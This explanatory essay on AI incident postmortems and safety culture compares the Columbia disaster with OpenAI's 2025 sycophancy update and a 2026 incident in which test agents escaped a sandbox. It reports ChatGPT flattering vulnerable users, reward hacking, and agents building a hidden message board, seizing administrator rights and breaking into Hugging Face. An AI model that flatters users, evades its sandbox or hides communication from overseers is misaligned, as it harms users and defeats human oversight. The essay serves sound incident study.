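# AI incident postmortems, safety culture and ignored staff warnings

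## What a postmortem is and how it can show safety culture

A postmortem is a written account of an incident that explains what happened, why it happened and what will change. Software companies have long written them after outages, and AI companies now write them when a model misbehaves. OpenAI published postmortems after an April 2025 update made its chatbot, ChatGPT, too flattering, and again in 2026 after its AI agents (models that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks) broke into another company's systems. Readers want to know what the technical fault was, but also whether anyone inside the company saw the trouble coming and, if so, what the company did about it. Investigators in nuclear power, aviation and spaceflight have studied that second question for decades, and much of the vocabulary comes from them.

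### Postmortems and blame

The most widely copied model for software postmortems comes from site reliability engineering, the work of keeping large online services running. *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter of Google's handbook on site reliability engineering, describes a postmortem as a record of the incident, its impact, the steps people took to contain it, its root causes and the follow-up work. Teams decide in advance which events call for one, typically downtime beyond a threshold, any loss of data, an emergency intervention by the engineer on call, a slow repair or a failure of monitoring. Senior engineers review the draft and check, among other things, whether the root cause analysis goes deep enough. The finished document circulates inside the company.

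Google's postmortems are also blameless, meaning that they look for faults in systems and procedures and do not punish individuals for error. The writers assume that everyone involved meant well and did the right thing with the information they had. Google reasons that people who fear punishment hide problems, and that procedures are easier to fix than people. It gives the example of an engineer whose release took down a critical service for four minutes. He rolled it back at once, and colleagues gave him two bonuses and a round of applause at a company meeting.

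That assumption suits the engineer with the faulty release better than it suits a senior manager who heard an objection and overrode it. The manager had the information, so the question is why it had so little effect on the decision. The usual triggers for a postmortem are operating events, so they would also miss an overruled objection that caused no outage, although Google does let any stakeholder ask for a postmortem.

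A causal factor is a condition or action without which the incident would have been less likely or less severe. Most incidents have several, so the term is safer than "root cause", which can suggest that one fault explains everything. An organisational factor is a causal factor that lies in deadlines, staffing, incentives, authority or leadership decisions.

### Warnings and safety culture

An internal warning is a concern about a system's behaviour or safeguards that staff raise within the company. Escalation means passing that concern to someone with the authority to act on it. Decision rights are the rules on who may stop, approve or restart a test, a training run or a launch. A tester who tells a colleague that a new model gives strange answers has raised a warning. If the colleague does not pass it on, nobody has escalated it. If the head of testing hears of it but does not know whether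 she may hold back the launch, the problem is with the decision rights.

How a company handles such moments is a large part of its safety culture. An advisory group of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) introduced the term in 1986, after the Chernobyl accident (IAEA, 1998). The IAEA's *Safety Culture* defines it as an "assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" which ensures that safety issues, as an overriding priority, get "the attention warranted by their significance". This covers both how an organisation is structured and the attitudes of its people. Other bodies define it differently, and *What is safety culture?*, a guide from Britain's rail safety body, RSSB, says there is no universal definition. In plain terms, safety culture is the set of shared habits and priorities that determine how much weight safety gets when it conflicts with other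 aims.

### Five levels of cause

The psychologist James Reason developed the standard model accident investigators use to explain how organisations contribute to disasters. He distinguished active failures, which are slips and violations by people operating the system, from latent conditions, which designers and managers create long beforehand and which do no harm until something triggers them. In his model, each layer of defence has holes, like a slice of Swiss cheese, and an accident happens when the holes line up.

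Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann built on Reason's model to make a checklist for aviation, the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS). *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) summarises its four levels: unsafe acts, the preconditions for those acts, unsafe supervision, and organisational influences.

Ezell and colleagues then propose a version for AI agents, with three kinds of factor. System factors are choices in training and design. Contextual factors are conditions around the task, such as the tools and information the agent has. Cognitive errors are flaws in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts. If hidden text on a web page tricks an agent into sending a user's private data to a stranger, weak input filtering is a system factor and the malicious page is a contextual factor. The distinction helps engineers because each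 factor calls for a different repair. But the scheme has no separate category for why the company released an agent with weak filtering, so an analyst could fill in all three categories without considering deadlines or staffing decisions.

For a study of warnings, it helps to keep the upper levels of HFACS and add one for the technology. Neither Reason nor the designers of HFACS proposed the resulting five levels in this form, and they match HFACS only loosely in places, especially at the level of team procedure.

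| Level | What belongs there | Nearest counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| The model and its software | Training data, learning method, standing instructions, the code that links the model to its tools | System factors and cognitive errors in Ezell and colleagues |
| Task and environment | Unclear instructions, too much access, hostile or missing information | Preconditions in HFACS; contextual factors in Ezell and colleagues |
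| An individual's action | A misread result, a message left unsent | Unsafe acts in HFACS |
| Team procedure | Reviews, handovers, routes for escalation | Unsafe supervision in HFACS |
| The organisation | Deadlines, staffing, incentives, authority, leadership decisions | Organisational influences in HFACS |

### The loss of Columbia

The space shuttle Columbia broke up while returning to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing all seven crew members. Few accidents have left such a full record of what staff knew beforehand. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) traces the physical cause to a piece of insulating foam that came off the external fuel tank 81.7 seconds after launch and hit the leading edge of the left wing. The foam breached the heat shield, and sixteen days later superheated air entered through the hole and melted the wing from the inside.

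Engineers spotted the strike on film the day after launch. They could not see what damage it had done, so managers received three requests for pictures of the wing in orbit, which the military could have taken. Bob Page, who chaired the group that reviewed launch film, asked in person on the second day of the flight. On the sixth day, Bob White, a manager at the contractor United Space Alliance, telephoned on behalf of his worried staff, and Rodney Rocha, co-chair of the team analysing the strike, sent an e-mail. Two of the managers who received these requests contacted the Defense Department. NASA cancelled the requests on the morning of 22 January, within 90 minutes of the last call to the department.

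According to the Board's reconstruction of those 90 minutes, which it calls only likely, Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, asked several managers whether anyone had a "requirement" for images. They knew of none, and she ended the effort. She did not ask the team that was analysing the strike. Besides the three requests, the Board counted eight missed opportunities to discover the damage.

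The technical causal factors are the foam, the wing and a piece of software called Crater, which analysts used to estimate the damage. Its equation predicts how deep debris will dig into a heat-resistant tile, based on the debris's size, density and speed. Tests had validated Crater for debris of up to 3 cubic inches, but the foam measured about 1,200 cubic inches.

The task and its environment made the damage harder to assess. A camera that might have given a better view of the strike was out of focus because its lens was badly maintained. The crew could not see the damaged part of the wing from inside the shuttle. According to the Board, nobody in the mission's operational chain of command had the security clearance to know what military imaging could do.

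Individual actions also mattered. The engineer who ran Crater had used it only twice before and had doubts about applying it here, but did not consult more experienced colleagues at another site. The program predicted damage deeper than the tile itself, which the team discounted, partly because Crater had overstated damage in small tests. After learning of the refusal, Rocha wrote an e-mail calling it wrong and "bordering on irresponsible". He showed a colleague a printout but never sent the e-mail. He told the Board this was because he did not want to jump the chain of command.

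Team procedure explains part of that hesitation. NASA had rules for a formal "tiger team" in such cases, but nobody gave Rocha's group that status, so no manager was responsible for its work. The group sent its request through the engineering department instead of the mission's own chain of command, and managers took it for an engineer's wish. The group was then told that only a "mandatory need" would justify images. When investigators asked team members what the phrase meant, most of them shrugged. The mission management team met five times, although the rules required it to meet daily.

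Above all, NASA was under strain. If foam loss proved dangerous, NASA would have to delay the next flight, and perhaps also a part of the International Space Station that it badly wanted to finish. Its safety offices got their funding from the programmes they oversaw. Foam had also come off the same spot before. The Board found such losses on 7 of the 72 missions with usable images, including Columbia's last flight, and NASA had not known about all of them. Managers had grown used to foam loss, a pattern called normalisation of deviance. The engineers therefore had to prove that the shuttle was in danger before they could get the pictures that might prove it. In the Board's view, a sound safety culture instead requires proof that an operation is safe.

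The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that NASA's culture and structure "had as much to do with this accident as the External Tank foam". It criticised investigations that stop after finding the broken part and the person nearest to it, because they lead only to a new part and a retrained employee. In a passage reproduced by the news site Spaceflight Now, the Board wrote that individuals remained accountable, but that retirements and transfers alone would not solve NASA's problems. Its approach was therefore not blameless in Google's sense.

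Rocha's own team reported on 24 January that the strike posed no safety-of-flight issue, so this was not simply a case of managers ignoring engineers who knew of the danger. A later NASA account calls the team's conclusion simply wrong. The team had attached cautions, but the meeting hardly discussed them. It is also uncertain whether images would have saved anyone. Months before the Board's report appeared, when its chairman, Harold Gehman, was already asking Congress for changes in NASA's management, Furniss reported in the aviation magazine Flight International that it was unknown whether images would have altered the outcome. The failure to look is still a causal factor under the definition above if knowing about a breach would have improved the crew's chances at all.

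### What a company's document can show

In early briefings, NASA described to the Board a philosophy under which any employee could stop an operation at the first hint of a problem. The Board found that this "did not reflect reality". Rocha's unsent e-mail quoted the safety posters on NASA's walls, which urged staff to say so if something was not safe.

Specialists in safety culture treat gaps between what an organisation professes and what it does as their best evidence. The IAEA regards visible behaviour as the surface of a culture and holds that outsiders have to infer the shared assumptions underneath. Edgar Schein, an organisational psychologist quoted in nuclearsafety.info's *Nuclear Safety Culture*, advised looking for these gaps and then asking what drives the behaviour.

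A company's postmortem can provide one side of that comparison and sometimes both. It can establish dates, disclose that a warning existed, identify the level at which someone made the decision, and commit the company to changes that outsiders can check later. A postmortem that lists only software causes is harder to interpret. The company may have looked for organisational factors and found none, or it may have left them out, and readers can rarely tell which from the document alone. A postmortem also covers only one event, usually one that went wrong. Warnings that prevented an incident leave little public trace, so postmortems give a skewed sample of how a company treats its staff's concerns.

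Promised remedies deserve the same caution. Most of the changes the Board required before the next shuttle flight addressed the physical cause. Before that flight, critics complained in a statement published by SpaceRef that NASA's leaders had concentrated on those changes and missed chances to deal with organisational problems.

### Grading the evidence

The Board could draw on more than 30,000 documents and 200 formal interviews. Outsiders studying an AI company have far less evidence. Most of it is of five kinds, which differ in what they can prove.

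Sworn testimony ranks highest as evidence about a disputed event because the witness risks prosecution for lying and, in court, the other side can ask questions. It can still be unreliable, since memory fades and witnesses have interests to protect.

Messages from the time are nearly as good as evidence, and they are often better for showing what a person thought at a given moment, because the writer did not yet know the outcome. Later recollection is subject to hindsight bias, the tendency to find an outcome more predictable once it is known. When reporters have seen messages that the public has not, readers depend on the reporters' selection. A message also proves less than it may seem to. For example, Rocha's e-mail shows what he believed on 22 January, but no manager ever received it.

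Company documents are strong evidence when they admit something awkward, but weak evidence of the company's motives or virtues. They can also be accurate but incomplete. In Spaceflight Now's *Ham overcome by emotion when describing anguish* (2003), Ham says that she never received a formal request for images. That may well be true, but the Board found that a colleague had telephoned her about the informal requests.

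Court filings contain material of varying reliability, which has to be separated before anyone can grade it. A claim in a complaint is one side's allegation until the other side admits it or a court finds it to be true. An e-mail attached as an exhibit is better evidence than the complaint itself, though a lawyer chose which e-mail to attach.

Anonymous accounts rank last as evidence when nothing else supports them, because readers cannot judge what the source was in a position to know. They are more credible when several people independently agree or when documents support them. In the Columbia case, unnamed sources told Spaceflight Now that lower-level managers had mostly blocked the requests for images before they reached Ham. The Board, which had the logs and interviews, found that she had ended the effort herself.

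## Testers' doubts before the 2025 ChatGPT sycophancy update

Sycophancy in an AI model is a tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or the users' own interests. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it much more sycophantic. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), a summary by four former federal technology officials, lists some of the answers users reported. In one, ChatGPT told a user who claimed to have stopped taking medication and to hear radio signals through the walls that it was proud of them. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

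*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025), the postmortem OpenAI published on 2 May, is the fullest account of what happened inside the company. It matters here mainly because OpenAI admits that some of its own testers had doubts about the model and that it launched the model anyway. OpenAI had published a shorter statement a few days earlier. Willison (2025), in a blog post with the same title as the postmortem, called that first statement "relatively thin" and likened the second to a good outage postmortem.

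### The review before launch

To update GPT-4o, engineers train a base model on examples of good answers, then apply reinforcement learning. In this stage the model writes answers to a prompt, OpenAI rates them using several reward signals, and training makes the higher-rated kinds of answer more likely. Engineers often test many small adjustments separately, then combine them into one candidate and evaluate it for launch.

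OpenAI describes four main kinds of check. Offline evaluations score the model on fixed sets of prompts in areas such as maths, coding, chat and personality. Safety evaluations can block a launch, but at the time they mostly tested the model's responses to malicious users who want help causing direct harm and to high-stakes questions about subjects such as suicide. OpenAI also measured hallucination and deception, but more to track progress than to block a release. In spot checks, which staff call "vibe checks", experienced model designers talk to the candidate model and judge whether it behaves as it should. Finally, OpenAI gives a small number of users the new version in an A/B test and compares their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between paired answers and usage patterns.

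None of these checks measured sycophancy. OpenAI had already published a rule against it in the Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, and OpenAI staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o "for a while". Its researchers were also studying related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the chatbot, but that work was not yet part of the launch review.

The April candidate generally did well in offline evaluations, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it, but some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. According to OpenAI, the hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some worried more about a change in tone and style.

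The A/B result was weaker evidence than it looked because OpenAI had just trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the test used the same kind of rating as one of its measures. A model trained to win approval will tend to do well on such a test whether or not its answers are good for people. The spot checks were meant to catch problems that the automated scores and A/B tests might miss, and in this case they did.

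### How user feedback weakened the main reward

OpenAI's early diagnosis was that the sycophancy came from a combination of changes involving user feedback, memory of past conversations and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial alone. The update added a reward signal based on users' ratings, and users sometimes rate agreeable answers more highly. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

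An invented example shows how this can happen without any change to the main reward. Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan, and the model can give a candid answer or a flattering one. The candid answer scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.4 on predicted user feedback. The flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. The total reward is the main score plus the feedback score multiplied by a weight, *w*.

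| Weight on feedback (*w*) | Candid answer: 0.8 + 0.4*w* | Flattering answer: 0.6 + 0.9*w* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| 0.4 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 0.6 | 1.04 | 1.14 |

The flattering answer scores higher when 0.6 + 0.9*w* is greater than 0.8 + 0.4*w*, that is, when *w* is above 0.4. The main reward is 0.2 higher for the candid answer at every weight, but the feedback score is 0.5 higher for the flattering one, so a fairly modest weight is enough to reverse the ranking. Training repeats this comparison over many prompts and pushes the model towards whichever kind of answer scores higher.

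Separate tests can mislead, as an example with the same invented numbers illustrates. Suppose engineers try two changes, each adding a signal like this one with a weight of 0.25. With either change alone, the candid answer leads 0.9 to 0.825. With both, the combined weight is 0.5 and the flattering answer leads 1.05 to 1.0. OpenAI has not published its real weights. It says it has seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but it does not otherwise explain how memory or fresher data contributed.

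Lambert (2025) offers a more detailed guess in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, a commentary published two days after the postmortem. He thinks that OpenAI trained a separate model to predict whether a user would click thumbs-up or thumbs-down and used its predictions as a reward. Such a predictor is easy to over-optimise, because training finds answers that raise the predicted score without being any better. In his experience, reinforcement learning with several rewards always optimises the simplest one.

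Two OpenAI employees also commented publicly, and Georgetown Law collected their remarks. Joanne Jang, who led Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said that the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used the feedback. Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer, said that the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects. A system message, or system prompt, gives the model standing instructions before a conversation begins. In the postmortem, its fullest account, OpenAI mentions the system prompt only as part of the repair, so McLaughlin may have identified a contributing cause that the company left out.

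### The launch and the rollback

In its postmortem, OpenAI says it had to decide whether to hold back an update with good evaluations and A/B results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers." It launched the update because of positive signals from users who had tried the model. OpenAI acknowledges that this was the wrong call and that it should have paid closer attention to the testers.

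The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Staff watched early usage and feedback for two days, and by Sunday it was clear the model was not behaving as expected. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the worst effects quickly. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to avoid causing new faults.

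Lambert finds the decision easy to understand. He estimates that OpenAI checks hundreds of signals before a release, and most of them must have looked good. He writes that models often feel odd in ways that are hard to describe exactly, so researchers trained to improve measurable scores tend to trust the scores. Willison, by contrast, considers trusting the metrics over the vibe checks OpenAI's biggest mistake in the affair. Both relied on the postmortem and could not check its account of events.

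### The New York Times investigation

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some speaking with the company's approval and others anonymously. It reported that engineers made many versions of the April update and narrowed them down to a handful for A/B testing. The clear favourite was a version that staff came to call HH. Four employees said that users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

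The Model Behavior team then ran the vibe check. A member told the reporters that the team had found HH off because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's claim that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged the problem. If the channel existed before the launch, at least some testers could already name what was bothering them. The order of Hill and Valentino-DeVries's account implies that it did, but they give no date for the channel. Both versions could be true if staff discussed sycophancy in chat but never recorded it in the test results. The messages would probably settle the matter, but neither OpenAI nor the reporters have published them.

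Hill and Valentino-DeVries also report an earlier signal that OpenAI's postmortem does not mention. In March, Sam Altman, the chief executive, and other leaders received a wave of puzzling e-mails from people who believed ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Altman forwarded the messages to a few lieutenants and asked them to investigate. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, said on the record that this put the new behaviour "on our radar". The e-mails came from users and predate HH, so they were not warnings about the April update, but they gave the company a reason to test for this kind of behaviour.

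The rollback may have only partly fixed the problem. OpenAI went back to a version from late March, known internally as GG, and told users that its responses were more balanced. But Altman had complained on X that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and GG was one of them, so it may well have been more balanced than HH and still too flattering. The reporters write that the company kept GG because an even older version would have lost gains in maths, science and coding.

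A court filing unintentionally supports this. Tech Justice Law's *Carrier v. OpenAI* (2026), a complaint brought by the mother of a user who killed herself in July 2025, alleges that the April update made GPT-4o more servile. The first example it then gives is an answer from 21 April, in which ChatGPT took the user's side against her girlfriend's mother. But OpenAI began rolling out the update on 24 April, so unless the user was in the small A/B test, the answer came from an earlier version.

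### Engagement and the person who decided

In the postmortem, OpenAI lists patterns of use among its A/B measures but does not say how much weight it gave them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that by April 2025 the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT each day or week had become an important measure, and that HH did well on it. Hannah Wong, a spokeswoman, said that OpenAI wants "healthy engagement" and tracks whether users return because that shows the product is useful.

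The reporters give no numerical target for the April update. The one they report, a 5 per cent rise in daily active users by the end of the year, comes from an October 2025 memo, about six months after the launch. The evidence therefore supports the claim that returning users counted in HH's favour, but not that staff had to meet an engagement quota in April, let alone that they made the model sycophantic on purpose.

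Lambert rejects that last idea. Months before the Times investigation, he said many well-respected people he knew in the field believed the change was intentional. He blamed a simple training and evaluation error, partly because leading people who train model behaviour at AI companies had told him that user retention "isn't remotely on their radar". That may be true of the people who train the models, but the staff who choose between finished candidates could still consider return rates, and four employees said HH's return rates were good.

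The lawsuits allege intent more directly. Allan Brooks, a user, says that ChatGPT drew him into delusions. His amended complaint, published by Tech Justice Law (2025), claims that OpenAI "deliberately adjusted" its reward model to put user satisfaction first. It cites two quotations from OpenAI's postmortem, which show that OpenAI added the feedback signal on purpose. Nobody disputes that, but the company may not have wanted or expected more flattery. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges more broadly that sycophancy was a feature designed to prolong conversations, which would bring OpenAI more training data and more paying subscribers. These remain allegations, and OpenAI has denied liability in at least one other case over ChatGPT, according to the news aggregator Particle News.

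Nobody has publicly established who approved the launch. OpenAI writes only that "we" decided, and Georgetown Law listed this as an open question in July 2025. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was overseeing the update, but not that he made the final decision or that anyone overruled him. Florida's attorney general alleges that Altman personally chooses which ChatGPT features go into production, but cites no source and does not link the allegation to the April update. The claim in the Carrier complaint that Altman overruled his safety team concerns the hurried safety testing before GPT-4o's first launch in May 2024, not the April update.

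### Whether OpenAI ignored its testers

The warning is firmer in retellings than in the original reporting. The Decoder, a news site that summarised the Times investigation, wrote that Model Behavior "warned against the release" and that management approved it to prioritise engagement metrics. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team said HH felt off, and they explain why, but they do not report that the team asked the company to cancel or delay the launch.

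If OpenAI's account is right, whoever made the decision knew of the testers' doubts, compared them with the measurements and gave them too little weight. "Overruled" would then be a more accurate word than "ignored". The only evidence of this comparison is OpenAI's own word, although it is an awkward admission, since failing to hear the testers at all would have been easier to excuse.

As OpenAI describes it, the testers' warning was vague, which limited what a reviewer could do. A reviewer could still have asked the testers to show a few conversations that felt wrong and explain what bothered them. This would have taken perhaps an afternoon, and OpenAI does not say whether anyone did it.

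In the account Hill and Valentino-DeVries heard, the testers had identified two behaviours that could be tested. A reviewer could have written a hundred prompts in which a user proposes something foolish, collected answers from HH and from the version already in use, and asked colleagues to judge them without knowing which was which. Suitable material already existed. Anthropic, a rival company, had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022, and Georgetown Law links to two public sets of test questions. A quick test might still have missed the problem. Many sycophancy tests check whether a model changes its answer to suit a user's stated opinion, not whether it gushes praise, and a comparison with GG would have used an already too flattering version as the standard.

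A reviewer who remained worried had several options short of abandoning the update:

- release another of the handful of candidates that had reached the A/B test;
- retrain HH with less weight on user feedback;
- keep the A/B test running and read some of the conversations as well as counting clicks;
- change the system prompt before the launch, as OpenAI did three days after the rollout began.

Delaying the update would probably have had few public consequences for OpenAI, because the company expected the update to be fairly subtle and had not proactively announced it. Whether staff faced an internal deadline is unknown.

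The best defence of the decision is that testers' doubts may often come to nothing. OpenAI does not disclose how many earlier models felt slightly off to someone and then caused no trouble. If most did, stopping for any doubt would block nearly every launch, and only hindsight bias would make this one look like an obvious exception. That is a reason not to let testers veto a launch whenever they have doubts, but a short investigation would not have required a veto. As in the Columbia case, the people with doubts had to supply proof, and the review included no test that could have provided it.

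### What OpenAI promised

The most relevant promise in the postmortem is that OpenAI will treat problems with a model's behaviour, such as hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality, as possible grounds for blocking a launch, even when the only evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good. Under that rule, the doubts about HH could have been enough to stop its launch. The company also said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its launch review, give more weight to spot checks, improve offline evaluations and A/B tests, and sometimes let volunteers try a model in an "alpha" phase before release. It promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

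Outsiders can check the last of these by reading the announcements, but the rest are harder to check. Three months later, Georgetown Law found that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification. There were also technical reasons for doubt. Fortune (2025) reported just after the rollback that researchers saw no easy fix for sycophancy and thought a full solution would require substantial changes in how companies develop and train their models.

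In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default model and claimed significant progress in reducing sycophancy, according to Fortune (2025). Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe the new model as less validating and cite two outside tests. The advocacy group Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. A laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that it handled simulated mental health crises significantly better but still faltered when users described feeling addicted to chatbots. In October, according to the Daily Journal, OpenAI claimed that further work had cut the responses that fell short of its standards by 65 to 80 per cent. The company measured this itself, and the figure concerns users in distress more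 than everyday flattery.

All of this is evidence about the models and shows little about whether testers' doubts now carry more weight in launch decisions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's main conclusion was that it urgently needed sycophancy tests and had to speed up its existing work on them. That matches one of the promises, but they do not say how quickly the tests became part of the launch review. They also report that in October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange", telling all employees that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users. His message linked to the memo with the 5 per cent goal. OpenAI's promise about testers covers launches in which they object and the numbers look good. The reporters do not describe another such launch, so none of this proves that OpenAI broke the promise.

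## Early alerts before the 2026 Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to limit what they could reach, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July. More than six weeks earlier, OpenAI staff had seen an agent do specific things it had no permission to do, but the work continued. Their evidence was more concrete than in the sycophancy case, where, by OpenAI's account, testers had only a vague unease to report.

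Most of what outsiders know about those weeks comes from OpenAI's own accounts, a technical report published on 26 August 2026 and the accompanying blog post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI staff saw or did | Distance from the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team saw an agent exchanging unauthorised messages, and cases of forbidden internet access | 46 days before |
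| 27 June | On-call staff looked into a security alert and advised that the test need not stop | 14 days before |
| 5 July | Responders opened a security incident after an outage | 6 days before |
| 7 July | Tests of hacking ability resumed | 4 days before |
| 19 July | Responders looked into another alert and began stopping the tests | 6 days after it ended |
| 21 July | OpenAI told the public that its models were responsible | 8 days after it ended |

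### The first sighting in late May

OpenAI's research environment had a shared service called Artifactory, from which agents could install software without contacting the public internet. On 12 May, agents that lacked a file they needed for a training task began leaving notes for each other there, the first of which asked other agents to upload a missing file. The notes grew into what OpenAI calls a message board, which let agents on separate tasks swap information. Nobody at the company had intended to create it.

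By 26 May agents had also found an unauthorised way onto the internet. Around the same time, according to OpenAI, one of its teams noticed an agent using the message board and saw cases of unauthorised internet access. The technical report mentions this in one sentence. OpenAI does not say which team it was, what its members thought they were seeing, whether they had the authority to halt a training run, or whom they told.

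The technical report supports the conclusion that at least one team saw the activity, and that six weeks later the leaders in charge of incident response did not know the message board existed. The team may have told a research manager who thought little of it, or it may have told nobody. Other accounts make stronger claims. *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, by Metz and Stone, reports that the company knew of the internet access as early as late May. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, goes further and interprets the team's conduct as a decision not to interfere and not to tell anyone higher up.

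What the team saw could have looked innocent. Some research tasks were allowed to browse through a controlled channel, so internet traffic from an agent was not strange in itself. Researchers also expect models to cheat. OpenAI describes reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by a route the designers did not intend, as a long-standing problem, and says it has patched the vast majority of the cases it has observed. A researcher who caught an agent fetching a file from the web might have treated it as one more hack to patch. This is a guess, but OpenAI hints at something similar when it writes that such behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. Behaviour outside those categories may have no team responsible for it.

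Intervening would probably have helped most in late May, because the agents were still learning. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release drove most of the later break-in, and it trained while the message board and internet access were available. OpenAI's reviewers later examined the records of one of the training runs behind that model and found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply as training went on. Intervening in May would have closed the channel and might also have kept the model from practising how to use it.

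### The alert of 27 June

On 27 June a security monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to a port sweep, a systematic search for open connections on other machines. Responders traced it to agents taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. They also found that the agents were using Artifactory as an improvised message board and as a "network pivot", a foothold for reaching other parts of the network. According to OpenAI, the on-call staff then "advised that stopping the evaluation run was not required".

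The word "advised" leaves open who made the decision. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on-call staff "determined" that the evaluation did not need to stop, which would mean they made the decision. But advice normally goes to someone else, perhaps the researchers running the test, who could still have stopped it. OpenAI does not identify the recipient. The on-call staff misjudged the danger if the decision was theirs, but if someone else had the authority, that person may have heard only that security had no objection.

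The staff had some reason to let the run continue. ExploitGym is a hacking test, and OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to find out how much the models could do. A port sweep is roughly what such a test might look like to an observer. Hacking tests probably set off many harmless alarms, although OpenAI does not say how many, and stopping every run that triggered one would soon frustrate the researchers.

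By the end of their investigation, the responders knew much more than the alert had shown. They had found agents from separate runs communicating with each other and moving through the network, even though the test's safety depended on keeping agents isolated. They also had reason to doubt the test's results, because ExploitGym measures whether a model can find and exploit a flaw by itself, and agents that share hints make that measurement unreliable. Even without the security concerns, this was grounds to pause the run and start again.

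The responders also seem to have missed the most serious problem, which was that agents had obtained administrator rights over Artifactory the evening before the alert. OpenAI writes that responders investigated again on 5 July and "this time" found evidence of this access, which suggests that the June investigation had not found it. The test kept running, and by 29 June agents could run their own code inside Artifactory, which they continued to use heavily for another week.

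### The outage and the restart

Late on 4 July, the agents' traffic overloaded Artifactory, and the service went down. A monitoring alert followed on 5 July. WIRED points out that OpenAI's report does not explain why the alert came a day after the outage. While restoring the service, responders found an unauthorised user account and other signs that someone had gained administrator control of Artifactory, and they opened a security incident.

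Staff then took the Artifactory service offline, kept a copy of its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. OpenAI dates the opening of the incident to 19:50 UTC, and a rebuilt Artifactory was online by 01:16 the next morning. Staff blocked the routes the agents had used, and on 6 July they reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes Artifactory. Tests of hacking ability resumed on 7 July.

At that point the responders seem to have seen the event as a server breach through a software flaw. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), which covers OpenAI's August talk at the Black Hat security conference, adds that the internal investigation had shown that the agents were responsible. OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem, and on 6 July three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed. But just after midnight UTC on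 8 July, agents reached the public internet again, and by that afternoon they had a new message board.

On 6 July this looked like a near miss, the safety term for an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. OpenAI's own models had seized control of an internal server but, as far as the responders knew, had harmed nobody outside the company. OpenAI could have kept the hacking tests suspended until someone had explained how the agents had got that far. It writes that the tests "resumed", so someone had evidently suspended them, at least for the repair. It does not name the person who approved the restart or say what that person required first.

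The message board should have counted heavily in that decision. Suppose 1,000 agents work separately, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way out of the sandbox. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 63 per cent, and on average one agent gets out. If the agents can leave messages, the one that succeeds can tell the other 999 how it did it. Patching that hole does little good if the next group of agents can find another and share it just as quickly. Patching the server and carrying on is a reasonable response if a single agent seems to have got lucky, but a manager who knows that the agents are pooling their discoveries has to ask how to stop them communicating.

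### What the security leaders knew

OpenAI says that when staff made the repairs of 5 and 6 July, the existence of the message board and the significance of the messages "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response".

Press accounts of the Black Hat talk, published three weeks before the technical report, gave a different impression. Axios wrote that OpenAI had cleared the message board by 6 July. Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months leading up to Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company discovered the messages in early July and shut the operation down. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Admits Its Own AI Agents Secretly Built a Hidden Message Board* reported that the board had grown for about two months without staff noticing.

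The last of these claims contradicts the technical report, according to which staff noticed the board in late May and again on 27 June. The speakers may have meant that the security leaders had not noticed it, or they may not yet have known about the earlier sightings. The other two claims are easier to reconcile with the report. Responders removed the message board when they took the old Artifactory offline, whether or not their leaders knew it was there, so a speaker who learned about the board afterwards could truthfully say in August that the company had cleared it in July.

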